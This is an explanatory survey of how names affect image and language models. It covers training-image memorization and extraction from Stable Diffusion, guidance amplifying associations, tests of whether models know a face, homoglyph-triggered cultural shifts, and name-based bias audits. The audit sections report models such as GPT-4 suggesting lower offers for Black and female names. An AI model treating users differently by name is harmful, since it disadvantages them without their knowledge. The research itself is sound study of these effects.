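Stable Diffusion 2.1 already pads prompts with exclamation marks. Its developers replaced the original CLIP encoder with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction that brought the new padding with it. Exact copies of training images are also much rarer in 2.1. In a 2023 search that Kim and No cite, Ryan Webster found 86 prompts that produced them in version 1.4 but only 4 in version 2.1.

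Kim and No argue that the padding is the main reason for this drop. But version 2.1 was also trained on deduplicated data, and duplicates are a known cause of memorization, so deduplication could account for much or all of the drop.

They reply that earlier research found deduplication alone does not fully eliminate memorization. That is a weak argument, because some exact copies remained in version 2.1 too. The experiment with exclamation marks is better evidence, since it changed the padding in version 1.4 without changing the training data. However, version 1.4 was trained with end markers as padding, so exclamation marks are an unfamiliar input that might disrupt a stored image whatever role the padding played during training.

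Webster also searched for template copies, in which the model reproduces most of a training image but changes some parts. He found 219 prompts that produced them in version 1.4 and 215 in version 2.1. If repeated end markers were the main cause of memorization in general, neutral padding should have reduced these copies as well. Deduplication fits the pattern more easily, because a filter for near-identical images can miss images that share only a layout. However, the counts depend on how Webster searched, and Kim and No's claim covers only exact copies.

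Kim and No's results are good evidence that padding helps bring back memorized images in version 1.4, but they don't show how much of the improvement in 2.1 is due to the new padding. Measuring that would take four otherwise identical models, one for each combination of training data (original or deduplicated) and padding (end-marker or neutral). Kim and No did not run such an experiment.

The result also concerns one encoder design. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested six image models by replacing either the word vectors or the padding vectors with padding that contained no information about the prompt. Some models used padding during text encoding, and others only while forming the picture. According to Kim and No, that study described padding as unlikely to carry meaning in models like Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder stays fixed while the generator learns. Kim and No's own experiments contradict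 this for version 1.4, at least for memorized prompts.

Kim and No chose version 1.4 because most earlier research on memorization had used it, and they note that nobody had yet examined Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux systematically. The padding effect may not carry over to a model such as *Z-Image*, which uses a language model as its text encoder and so has no CLIP end marker to repeat.

### How guidance sharpens an association

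A simple calculation shows how strongly guidance can amplify a name's associations, though it is an idealization.

Define the fit of a picture as the number of times more probable it is with the prompt than without it:

fit(picture) = p(picture | prompt) / p(picture)

At each step, the model's noise estimate indicates which changes to the grid would make the picture more probable. In mathematical terms, it follows the slope of the logarithm of the probability. Guidance multiplies the prompt's contribution to this slope by the scale s. Multiplying a logarithm by s is the same as raising the original quantity to the power s, so the guided slope corresponds to

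weight(picture) ∝ p(picture) × fit(picture)^s

Suppose that, without a prompt, a model generates pictures of a man at breakfast with a pipe as often as without one, and that "Sherlock Holmes eating breakfast" fits the pictures with a pipe three times better. At a guidance scale of 1, the odds of a pipe are 3 to 1, so a quarter of the pictures have none. At 7.5, the value Kim and No used, the odds are 3^7.5, or about 3,800 to 1, so nearly every picture has a pipe.

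Even a slight preference grows noticeably. If the prompt fits pictures with a pipe only 1.2 times better than pictures without one, the odds of a pipe rise from 1.2:1 to about 4:1.

Guidance can also make a rare feature common. Suppose only one picture in ten has a pipe when there is no prompt. Without guidance, a threefold better fit to "Holmes" makes the odds of a pipe 1 to 3, so most pictures of Holmes have no pipe. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the odds become about 420 to 1 in favor of the pipe.

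In practice, guidance does not sample exactly from this distribution. It applies the formula to noisy grids at every step, and sharpening a distribution after adding noise gives a different result from sharpening it before. The network's estimates are also imperfect, and the program takes a limited number of steps. The actual share of pictures without a pipe may therefore differ from one in 3,800.

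Lowering the scale is an imprecise way to remove the pipe. At a scale of 3, the odds in the first example fall to 27 to 1, but the pull toward Holmes's face weakens too.

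## When a name brings back a stored photograph

When prompted with only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a near-copy of the American evangelist's Wikipedia profile picture. In the training data, the picture had the longer caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz".

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, reported this case of verbatim memorization. They measured how far apart two pictures are by comparing them value by value:

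distance(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where d is the number of pixel values and each value runs from 0 to 1. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. The generated picture of Lotz was 0.031 from the original. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 moves it by about 0.02.

By this measure, a good likeness of a person is usually not a copy of a training image. The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced an entirely recognizable image of Obama, but even the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away from it.

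### A search through 175 million pictures

Nasr and colleagues expected Stable Diffusion to copy mainly images that appeared many times in its training data. They used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among its 160 million training images, then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images.

To find the copies, the researchers first compared the 500 pictures generated for each caption. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they flagged a probable copy if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. Plain gray backgrounds made some unrelated pictures look alike, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged how similar two pictures were by the pair of tiles that differed most.

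They found 94 training images that the model had reproduced to within a distance of 0.15, about one for every 3,700 captions. They found about a dozen more by checking the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye. A recognizable person was the main subject in 58 percent of the extracted images. Another 17 percent showed products for sale, and 14 percent showed logos and posters.

Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. This was almost inevitable because the search began with duplicated images. The researchers therefore also tested the 10,000 images that least resembled the rest of the training data, and Stable Diffusion reproduced none of them.

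They repeated both tests on Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images, which they call a significantly higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. That comparison isn't fair, because the list for Stable Diffusion was 350 times longer and included images with far fewer duplicates. The test with unusual images is better evidence that Imagen reproduces training images at a higher rate. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, and each of those 3 appeared only once in its training data, so duplication isn't strictly necessary either.

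### How a name becomes a key to one picture

Many heavily duplicated training images are never reproduced. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, examined about 50 groups of near-identical images from Stable Diffusion's training data, each containing at least 250 copies. Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely reproduced a group's image only when the group's captions were also similar.

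They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small datasets with different kinds of captions. The model copied least when every image had the caption "An image", and most when each image had its own machine-written description. Unique captions made of random words led to less copying than the descriptions, so a caption seems most likely to bring back a picture when it is both specific and related to that picture. Giving each duplicated image 20 different captions reduced copying, even when the image appeared more often.

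The training objective explains why a rare, highly specific name can retrieve a whole photograph. The model minimizes squared error, so its best guess at any step is the average of the training images that fit both the caption and the noisy grid. At the first step, the grid is nearly pure noise and rules out almost no images, so the best guess for "Barack Obama" is close to a blurry average of many different portraits. Later steps sharpen this blur into one of many possible pictures, depending on the noise. If a name appears only with copies of one photograph, the average is that photograph, whatever the noise.

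Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, observed that captions that triggered copies produced a clear picture after a single denoising step, while other captions produced a blur. He used this difference to search for copies with far less computation than Nasr and colleagues had needed.

The number of training images for a name can be misleading. Three hundred different photographs of a politician would be close to the imitation threshold, and the model might draw her in new scenes. If all three hundred images were copies of one campaign portrait, the model could reproduce that portrait when prompted with her name.

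Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, tested whether variety among images that share a label affects memorization. They trained small models on tiny pictures with labels such as "car", and repeated certain target images a fixed number of times. When each target shared its label with 400 different images, the models reproduced 18.0 percent of the targets. When those 400 entries were instead 25 images repeated 16 times each, the models reproduced 80.7 percent. Using the 25 images only once each gave 86.0 percent, so the difference came mostly from the variety of the images, not the number of entries.

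Yin and colleagues traced part of the effect to later training on other images, which partly reverses the weight changes made when the model learned a target. Varied images reverse more of those changes. When the researchers gave a model trained on repetitive data the corrective effect from varied data, the share of generated pictures that copied a target fell from 2.5 to 1.6 percent. The opposite swap raised copying in the model trained on varied data from 0.4 to 1.2 percent. The experiment used class labels rather than names, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide, but the result fits the contrast between Lotz and Obama.

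### Webster's 500 prompts

Most later research on memorization in Stable Diffusion relies on a list of 500 captions that Webster released as likely triggers. He labeled 345 of them:

| Label | What the model reproduces | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The image that had this caption in training | 86 |
| Retrieved | A training image with a different caption | 30 |
| Template | Most of a training image, with some parts changed | 229 |
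| None | Unconfirmed | 155 |

Template copies often come from online shops. A seller might post the same photograph of a furnished room dozens of times, changing only the carpet color, and the model learns the room as a fixed scene with a variable carpet. Webster also typed around 100 of the prompts into Midjourney v4, whose training data are secret, and still found copies of all three kinds.

Researchers have often treated all 500 prompts as memorized. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes them as prompts whose generated pictures score above 0.7 against the memorized image on SSCD, the copy-detection score. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) compared 20 new pictures per prompt with the image that had that caption in training, and only 135 of 446 prompts produced any picture that scored above 0.7. The two results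 may be compatible, since retrieved and template copies can resemble a different training image. But they show that not every prompt counted as memorized brings back the photograph it captioned.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, object to any fixed threshold, because a score of 0.5 or 0.7 has no known error rate. Comparing a picture with random images doesn't solve the problem. When they tried this on 2,365 images that the model had not memorized, the test wrongly flagged 596 as memorized. A picture generated from a caption resembles the image that had that caption more than it resembles a random image, because both show the same subject. Names make this mistake especially easy. A new picture of Johnny Depp will look more like an existing photograph of him than like a random image, even if the model never memorized that photograph.

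Majhi and Bagchi compared each suspected copy with unmemorized images that had gone through the same process with their own captions. Their test confirmed 36 of 61 images that earlier work had listed as memorized, with an expected share of false alarms of at most 5 percent. A version of the test designed to detect occasional copies confirmed 46.

### How the copy forms, and how to prevent it

Kim, Kim and Lee also worked out how guidance brings a stored photograph into the picture. At the first step, the estimate with the prompt is already close to the photograph, while the estimate without a prompt is close to the average of all training images. Guidance combines them into approximately

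average + s × (photograph − average)

so at a scale of 7.5, it exaggerates every difference between the photograph and the average image 7.5 times. The result goes into the grid, which the model reads again when it makes both estimates at the next step. The estimate without a prompt can therefore pick up the photograph from the grid. If both estimates have reached the photograph by the last step, guidance has no difference left to exaggerate, and the output is the photograph itself.

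The derivation assumes an ideal network, but measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 broadly agree with it. The derivation also helps explain the remedy in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024), which leaves guidance off at first and switches it on later. This removes the early exaggeration.

Guidance isn't the only cause. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) found in *You Don't Need All That Attention* that the pictures still had an average similarity of 0.571 to the training images at a guidance scale of 1, where guidance doesn't exaggerate the prompt's effect.

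Their own remedy, GUARD, looks for tokens that receive unusually strong attention and makes a second estimate with that attention turned down. It then steers toward the second estimate and away from the ordinary one:

estimate = ε(empty) + s × [ε(reduced) − ε(empty)] − r × [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

Here r sets how strongly the program avoids the ordinary estimate. The researchers looked for these tokens separately in each prompt because the pattern varies. The end marker receives unusually strong attention in exact copies but not in typical template copies, so a fixed rule that weakens it helps with only some cases. (The padding after it also plays a large part in version 1.4, as Kim and No's experiments showed.)

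The table gives average SSCD similarity to the training image, with each method at its most effective setting. The first three rows include only prompts that initially scored above 0.7.

| Model and type of copy | No remedy | Random words added to the prompt | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, exact | 0.875 | 0.328 | 0.079 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, template | 0.776 | 0.617 | 0.517 |
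| Stable Diffusion 2.0, template | 0.735 | 0.543 | 0.193 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 39 prompts | 0.337 | 0.286 | 0.168 |

GUARD nearly eliminates the similarity for exact copies, but the similarity for template copies in version 1.4 still averages above 0.5. For exact copies, GUARD also lowers the automatic score for how well the picture matches the prompt, from 0.346 to 0.266. Ordinary prompts score about 0.299.

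When a prompt names a person, a useful remedy has to remove the stored photograph and keep the person. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*. Early in generation, their method spreads attention across neighboring tokens. Throughout generation, it doubles the weight of the prompt's words and cuts the weight of the padding to a tenth. In one example, the training photograph shows a musician playing guitar, while the new picture shows the musician performing with a microphone, as requested.

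Joo and colleagues scored the pictures for similarity to the training image, match with the prompt and general appeal. None of these scores directly measures whether the face is right. That could be a serious gap for Ann Graham Lotz, because if a model's training data included only one photograph of her, a remedy that stops the model from reproducing that photograph may make it generate a face that isn't hers.

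### Old prompts on a newer model

Zhao and colleagues also ran Webster's 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model with a substantially different design. Only 39 passed a similarity score of 0.3, and their average was 0.337, so most of these pictures fall well short of the 0.5 that Kim and No require for a copy.

This shows that Stable Diffusion 3 has largely lost the copies on this list, but not that it memorizes little, because Webster collected the prompts by looking for failures in Stable Diffusion 1. Suppose the newer model's training data contain 400 copies of a novelist's publicity photograph, all captioned with her name. If she is not on Webster's list, the retest can't detect whether the model memorized the photograph. A photograph on the list might also have a new caption in the newer data, in which case the old caption is no longer the right prompt to retrieve it. Zhao and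 colleagues point out that the prompts came from earlier models, and that memorization may arise differently in the new design.

Webster's list isn't complete even for the old models. *MemBench* (2024) introduced a search method that can keep finding new trigger prompts. Researchers have had few verified cases to study in newer models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) found so few in SDXL that it trained the model to memorize 51 of Webster's image-caption pairs. These planted copies are suitable for testing a remedy, but they can't be used to estimate how many images SDXL had memorized from its original training.

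A better test would start with the most duplicated images in the newer model's own training data, which outsiders often can't see. Without those data, researchers could use the first stage of Nasr and colleagues' method, generating 500 pictures for each of several thousand names and looking for names that keep producing the same picture. To confirm a copy, they would still have to find the original, perhaps with a web image search.

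### What follows for other names

The rate of one copied image per 3,700 captions comes from the captions most likely to trigger copies. A randomly chosen name was probably much less likely to retrieve a stored photograph from the same version of Stable Diffusion. However, the search missed some kinds of copies, including template copies, so its total is not an upper limit on what the model had memorized.

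It is also unclear whether prompts that name a person are riskier than other prompts. People are the main subject of 58 percent of the extracted images, but Nasr and colleagues don't say what share of the 350,000 captions named a person. If that share was also about 58 percent, naming a person would not add to the risk.

Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1, and about 1.2 percent of the resulting pictures had a similarity score above 0.5 with a training image. Some of these were false alarms caused by simple textures, but the researchers also missed copies because they searched only about 40 percent of the training data. One user asked for a "flower made of fire" in the style of the artist Artgerm and received a near-copy of an orchid picture by someone else, so the name in a prompt is not always what triggers the copying.

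A famous name can still contribute to a copy when other words in the prompt narrow down which pictures match. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* reports that many copies from Webster's list relate to celebrities, films or book titles, and its example prompts include "Clint Eastwood Camp Pendleton". Thousands of pictures fit "Clint Eastwood", but very few also fit "Camp Pendleton", a military base. Film and book titles may be similarly risky because the same poster or cover appears with them again and again.

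There may be a range of cases between an exact copy and an ordinary association. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) studied prompts in which one concept crowds out the others, and measured how strongly each prompt changes the model's first noise estimate. The change was largest for memorized prompts, smaller for prompts with a dominant concept, and smallest for balanced ones. This suggests that a name can dominate a picture without reproducing a particular photograph, though it doesn't prove that memorization and dominance have the same cause.

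A user can check for a copied photograph by running the same prompt several times with different starting noise. If the pose, crop and background stay the same along with the face, the model is probably reproducing a stored photograph, but if only the face stays the same, it is probably generating the person's likeness.

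## What models infer from names they do not recognize

Running a prompt several times can also show whether the model recognizes the name. If even the face changes from run to run, the model is probably making one up to fit the name. Alper and colleagues based a test on this idea. It uses only the generated pictures, so it works even when developers disclose nothing about their models.

### Real names and near misses

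Their dataset, NAMESAKES, contains 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages and freely licensed photographs, from the very famous to the obscure. They measured fame by the logarithm of page views. They also altered each person's name by replacing every part with the most similarly spelled name that began with the same letter, so "Jodie Foster" became "Jolie Fuster" and "Katie Holmes" became "Kathie Holes".

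They tested SDXL-Base, Flux1-Dev and a faster version of each, SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model generated four pictures per name from the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by the name. Face-recognition software then converted each face into an embedding of length one, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated faces.

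The reference similarity measures how closely the pictures resemble the real person. It is the average cosine between the k generated faces e₁ … e_k and the face g in the Wikipedia photograph:

reference similarity = (1/k) Σ eᵢ · g

People who were more famous, as measured by page views, tended to score higher, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model. The page views came from a single day in January 2026, well after these models were trained, which may have weakened the correlation.

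Alper and colleagues tried to predict this score without the photograph. Their main measure is dispersion, the average squared distance of the faces from their mean ē:

dispersion = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Because every embedding has length one, the dispersion equals 1 − ‖ē‖². If each pair among four faces has cosine similarity c, then ‖ē‖² is the average of 16 products, four equal to 1 and twelve equal to c, so the dispersion is 0.75 × (1 − c). Four similar faces with c = 0.8 have a dispersion of 0.15, and four dissimilar ones with c = 0.2 have a dispersion of 0.60. The altered names had an average dispersion of 0.58 in SDXL-Base, so the faces for a single altered name differed, on average, about as much as the four dissimilar faces.

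Low dispersion can be misleading, because some models produce much the same face for many different names. The second measure, centroid similarity, checks for this. It takes the mean face for a name, rescaled to length one and written ê, and finds the closest match among the mean faces ê′ of other names:

centroid similarity = max ê · ê′

When a model recognizes an actor's name, the average of the faces it generates for that name should not resemble anyone else's average face. An unfamiliar name such as "Jolie Fuster" should score higher on this similarity, because the model generates similar faces for other unfamiliar names that suggest the same kind of person.

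The table shows how well the two measures together separate real names from altered ones, using names held out from the fitting. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Variation in likeness explained | Real and altered names told apart | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 58% | 79% | 90% | 70% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 72% | 78% | 61% |
| Flux1-Dev | 35% | 75% | 83% | 63% |
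| Flux1-Schnell | 33% | 75% | 79% | 65% |

Fame alone explains at most 28 percent of the variation in likeness (the square of 0.53), so the test predicts likeness better than fame does in all four models. Dispersion by itself explains 55 percent of the variation in SDXL-Base but only 14 percent in Flux1-Schnell. Alper and colleagues attribute the difference to the less varied pictures that the Flux models and the faster versions produce.

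The test appears to detect whether the model has learned a person's face, not just whether a name is spelled oddly, as in "Davud Mickley Evins" for the director David Mickey Evans. If it detected only odd spellings, it should also separate obscure people's names from their altered versions, but it did no better than chance among the least famous tenth of the dataset.

Some altered names may still be too familiar. SDXL's CLIP-type encoders may treat similar spellings almost alike, as Stable Diffusion's did with Thandie and Thandiwe Newton. If "Kathie Holes" still produces Katie Holmes's face, the test correctly detects a known face, but the scoring counts it as a mistake. The accuracies in the table could therefore be a little too low.

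The test can also be wrong about whose face a model has learned. If a model drew Jeff Bezos every time someone typed his father's name, "Miguel Bezos", the low dispersion would suggest that it had learned Miguel's face. Centroid similarity would reveal the problem only if Jeff Bezos were among the comparison names. Alper and colleagues mention the related problem of shared names, such as Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the machine-learning researcher. They advise against relying on the test alone to decide whether a model has memorized a particular person.

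### Where the test works less well

Alper and colleagues estimate that 938 of the 1,269 people are White and 757 are men. In SDXL-Base, the two measures explain 60 percent of the variation in likeness for White people and 39 percent for Black people. In Flux1-Dev, they explain 44 percent of the variation for men and 15 percent for women.

The face-recognition software may cause part of this gap. Alper and colleagues asked online workers to rate how closely SDXL-Base's pictures of 100 people resembled the real faces, with nine ratings per person. The correlation between these ratings and reference similarity was 0.74 for White people, 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. Reference similarity is less reliable for some groups, so a poor prediction of it doesn't necessarily mean the test missed a memorized face.

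Separating real from altered names doesn't depend on the photograph, and the pattern is different. SDXL-Base gave the best separation for the names of Black people. However, the altered names were matched to the real ones only by spelling, so a real name and its altered version may suggest different ethnic groups, which could make them easier to tell apart for reasons unrelated to memorization.

### What goes into the guess

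An image generator has to draw a face for "Jolie Fuster", so it fills in an age, a gender and a skin color from what it has learned about similar names. To show these guesses, Alper and colleagues blended the faces that SDXL-Base generated for each of three unfamiliar names: "Zayden Chuckson", "Gertrude Schwartz" and "Mehmet Demir". The separate faces for a name varied, but the blend kept the features they shared, including apparent gender, race and age. The blends are only an illustration, and the researchers did not check how well they match real people with such names.

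A model's default face probably matters most when a name gives few clues. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of synthetic faces, all the image models tested overrepresented people under 40 when the prompt specified no demographic group, and most overrepresented White people. Hunyuan, a Chinese model, instead produced about 90 percent Asian faces. An unfamiliar name with no clear ethnic association might therefore yield different faces in different models.

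Guidance can turn a tendency into near uniformity. Suppose 30 percent of a model's faces have fair hair when there is no prompt, and a made-up Norwegian name raises this to 60 percent without guidance. The name multiplies the odds of fair hair by 3.5, from 0.43 to 1.5. In the idealized calculation used earlier for Sherlock Holmes's pipe, a guidance scale of 7, the setting for SDXL-Base in this study, raises that factor to the seventh power. The odds become 0.43 × 3.5⁷, or about 2,800 to 1, so almost none of the pictures would show the darker hair that 40 percent of the faces had without guidance.

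Even a single letter can affect what a model infers. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced one Latin character in a prompt with a look-alike from another script. Computers store such characters as different symbols even when people can barely tell them apart. When a Korean, Indian or Arabic character replaced the "o" in "of" in the prompt "A photo of an actress", OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced faces, clothes and jewelry stereotypical of that culture. When a Greek capital alpha replaced the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine", two of the four pictures looked like Athens.

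The word "of" names no culture, so the shift must come from the kind of text in which the non-Latin character usually appears. Struppek and colleagues traced the shift to the text encoder. They took the difference between CLIP's embeddings of a Latin and a non-Latin character and added it to the encoding of an ordinary English prompt. Stable Diffusion's pictures shifted toward the culture associated with the non-Latin character, although the prompt contained only Latin characters.

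The associations also depend on the training data. The letter "ọ", which occurs in both Vietnamese and several African languages, produced Vietnamese features in DALL-E 2 but African ones in Stable Diffusion. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association between scripts and cultures. Briefly retraining the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to treat five look-alikes as the ordinary letter "o" largely removed their effect.

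These tests covered models from 2022 and mostly used short prompts. A longer description or a celebrity's name could weaken the effect, so the letters in a name probably matter most when the model doesn't recognize the person. Typing "Ngọc" with the Vietnamese letter "ọ" may produce a different face than typing "Ngoc", though Struppek and colleagues didn't test this with names.

### When the name belongs to the user

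A chatbot can recommend a dinner recipe without assuming anything about the user's background, but it often has the user's name. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI found the user's name to be the most common item in ChatGPT's stored memories.

They tested what difference the name makes with 900 first names, 30 from each of 30 countries. They introduced the user by name and asked five language models, including GPT-4o-mini and a version of Llama, open questions about food, clothing and traditions. Another language model then judged whether each answer leaned toward one country's culture. Answers can lean toward a culture even without a name (often toward the United States, Türkiye, China or Italy), so the researchers subtracted that baseline:

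adjusted bias = share of leaning answers with the name − share without it

On average, a name raised the share of answers that leaned toward its associated culture from 0.1 to 5 percent for clothing and from 6.1 to 9.8 percent for traditions. The effect was strongest for names from East Asia, Russia and India. For some models, Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names made their countries' cultures come up less often than when no name was given.

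The judge disagreed with human labels 9 percent of the time, and many of the measured effects are smaller than that. Subtracting the baseline removes errors that are equally common with and without a name, but not errors that the name causes. The broad differences between countries are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

For names used in several countries, the answers favored the dominant countries. "Mark" scored 10.1 percent for the United States and 1.0 percent for Canada, while "Juan" scored 13.9 percent for Mexico and 3.0 percent for Peru. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening. They also asked models directly where each name came from, first allowing several guesses and then only one. For 92.5 percent of the Canadian names, the models included Canada among several guesses but chose another country when allowed only one.

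The United States is a sensible guess for "Mark" because it has far more people with that name than Canada does. But a chatbot that always guesses the United States is wrong about every Canadian Mark, whereas one that guesses in proportion to the population would sometimes be right about them.

### Requests for advice that differ only in the name

To test whether such guesses affect how a model treats people, an audit can send it the same request under different names. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) did this in *What's in a Name?* with 42 prompts and 40 names, repeating each combination 100 times for 168,000 answers in total. In one prompt they asked GPT-4 what to offer for a used bicycle, and in others they asked about a starting salary or a candidate's chances in an election.

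GPT-4 suggested lower opening offers for bicycles and cars when the seller had a name associated with Black people or women. Across most scenarios, names associated with Black women had the worst results. The main exception was basketball, where the answers favored Black athletes. Several other models of the time showed similar patterns.

The gaps depended on what else the prompt contained. When the researchers added an estimated market value, such as $500 for the bicycle, the offers became almost identical. Descriptive details reduced the gaps less reliably. In the prompts about buying a house, these details introduced a racial gap, and some of GPT-4's answers stated the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood.

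In the comparison by race, every name associated with Black people had the surname "Washington", and every name associated with White people had the surname "Becker". The first names varied, but the audit can't separate the effect of race from other associations of those two surnames. The comparison by gender doesn't have this problem.

Three audits from 2026 found much smaller differences between names, or none:

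- Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models on questions about health, salaries and the law. Adding a user's name made little or no average difference between Black and White users.
- Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan files and emergency cases that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.
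- Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on medical cases, with the patient's race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study survived correction.

These results don't rule out small biases. Vohra and Ravikiran found that applicants with names associated with Black people scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point hiring scale, a difference that was barely significant before correction and not significant after it. Their test on ranking loan applicants and patients wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a penalty of the size an earlier study had reported. In their smaller study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong painkillers.

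None of the three audits reran Salinas and colleagues' prompts, so their results don't establish that newer models have become fairer. The audits also gave the models more information, such as full résumés, vital signs, or a job's location and requirements. Adding a market value removed GPT-4's gap for bicycles, so the newer results may partly reflect more informative prompts. Running the original 42 prompts on current models, with several surnames per group, would help settle the question.

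Names are only one way to signal a group. Tonneau and colleagues compared them with African American dialect, earlier conversations, and direct statements of race. Dialect and direct statements often did lead to different answers, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the difference depended on the signal. A model that passes an audit that uses names could still treat people differently because of how they write.

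*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked five small open models which of two first names better fitted a sentence such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and collected 300,000 answers. The models tended to prefer women's names and popular names, and to favour names from the 1980s over those from the 2010s. The paper also reports a preference for White-associated names, but the estimated effect of race was in the opposite direction in two of the five models. The order of the names mattered more than any of these traits. Other things being equal, the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 to 1. Such a forced choice can reveal associations, but it shows little about what a model does when nobody asks it to choose between names.

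### Adaptation and stereotype

Some inferences from names are reasonable, because a name is good evidence of when someone was born. A name popular in the 1980s fits a sentence about someone who turned 45 in 2025 better than one popular in the 2010s. But Bhetwal and colleagues also found that the sentence about a person who "recently got in a fight with a spouse" drew more women's names than average, even though every fight between a husband and a wife involves one man and one woman.

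The case for adapting to a name is that a generic answer isn't neutral either. Without a name, the models in Pawar and colleagues' study still favored certain countries, and image models have default faces. Struppek and colleagues suggest that users could add a character from their own script to get pictures that better reflect their culture. A novelist who asks for a portrait of "Ingrid Solbakken" may have chosen the name because it suggests a Norwegian woman, and someone named Takashi may welcome a sushi suggestion. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues note in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* that such personalization often improves the user's experience, though it can also introduce bias.

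Such guesses can be wrong because a name is weak evidence of how a particular person lives. A user named Takashi may have grown up in São Paulo and want a recipe for feijoada. Pawar and colleagues argue that repeated wrong guesses can make people with mixed or migrant backgrounds feel misunderstood. The guesses can also affect how language models rank people. *Name of Thrones* reports that a Western first name raised the perceived status of East and Southeast Asian students, especially girls.

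Some people already expect to be judged by their names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), from OpenAI, cites a survey in which members of a Muslim community thought their names would be among the main reasons a language model would judge them unfairly. It also cites a survey in which 19 percent of job applicants had changed their names because they feared discrimination.

Salinas and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a model gives more cautious investment advice to people whose names suggest a racial minority. Because race correlates with wealth in the United States, cautious advice might suit them better on average. The researchers accept that some people would defend this difference in treatment, but they think it should result from a deliberate decision that weighs the benefits against the stigma and paternalism. It is usually better for the model to ask about income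 and savings, which are much better evidence of how much risk someone can afford and leave little for the name to add.

It also matters whether the user can see the guess and correct it. Takashi can tell that a list of Japanese dishes reflects an assumption about him, and he can ask for something else. If a chatbot suggests a lower salary because of his name, he has no reason to suspect that his name affected the number. Pawar and colleagues recommend training models to state the assumptions they make about users, which would help most in cases like the salary suggestion.

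## How famous characters appear when nobody names them

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They use the term "indirect anchors" for words or descriptions that call up a famous character without naming it.

The cause is the same as for Sherlock Holmes's pipe. If captions that mention Mario also mention plumbers and video games, the model learns to link those words with his name and appearance. Two words together can have a much stronger effect than either alone. Suppose Mario appears in 1,000 of the 100,000 training pictures whose captions contain "plumber" (1 percent) and in 20,000 of the million whose captions mention video games (2 percent). If only 600 captions contain both terms, but 540 of those pictures show Mario, the combination goes with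 him 90 percent of the time. Guidance then strengthens the tendency, as it does for the pipe.

### Searching for the right words

He and colleagues chose 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Doraemon. For each one, they had GPT-4 list 50 related keywords and write descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name. They then ranked the keywords to find the ones most likely to produce the character.

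One ranking uses the image model's own text encoder, g. It scores each keyword w by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the character's name C:

score(w) = g(C) · g(w) / (‖g(C)‖ ‖g(w)‖)

The other ranking orders keywords by how many texts in a collection contain both the keyword and the name, without using the model. He et al. did this for the English captions in LAION and for three collections of ordinary text.

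The researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to check whether each of thousands of pictures contained a copyrighted character. Its answers matched the majority of six human judges for 82.5 percent of a 200-picture sample. Agreement fell to 69 percent when the question named a specific character, so the researchers used the general question.

The table shows results for Playground v2.5, the open model they studied most closely. Figures with decimals are averages over repeated runs.

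| Prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The character's name | 30.3 |
| The name with one letter replaced at random | 8 |
| The name with three letters replaced | 1 |
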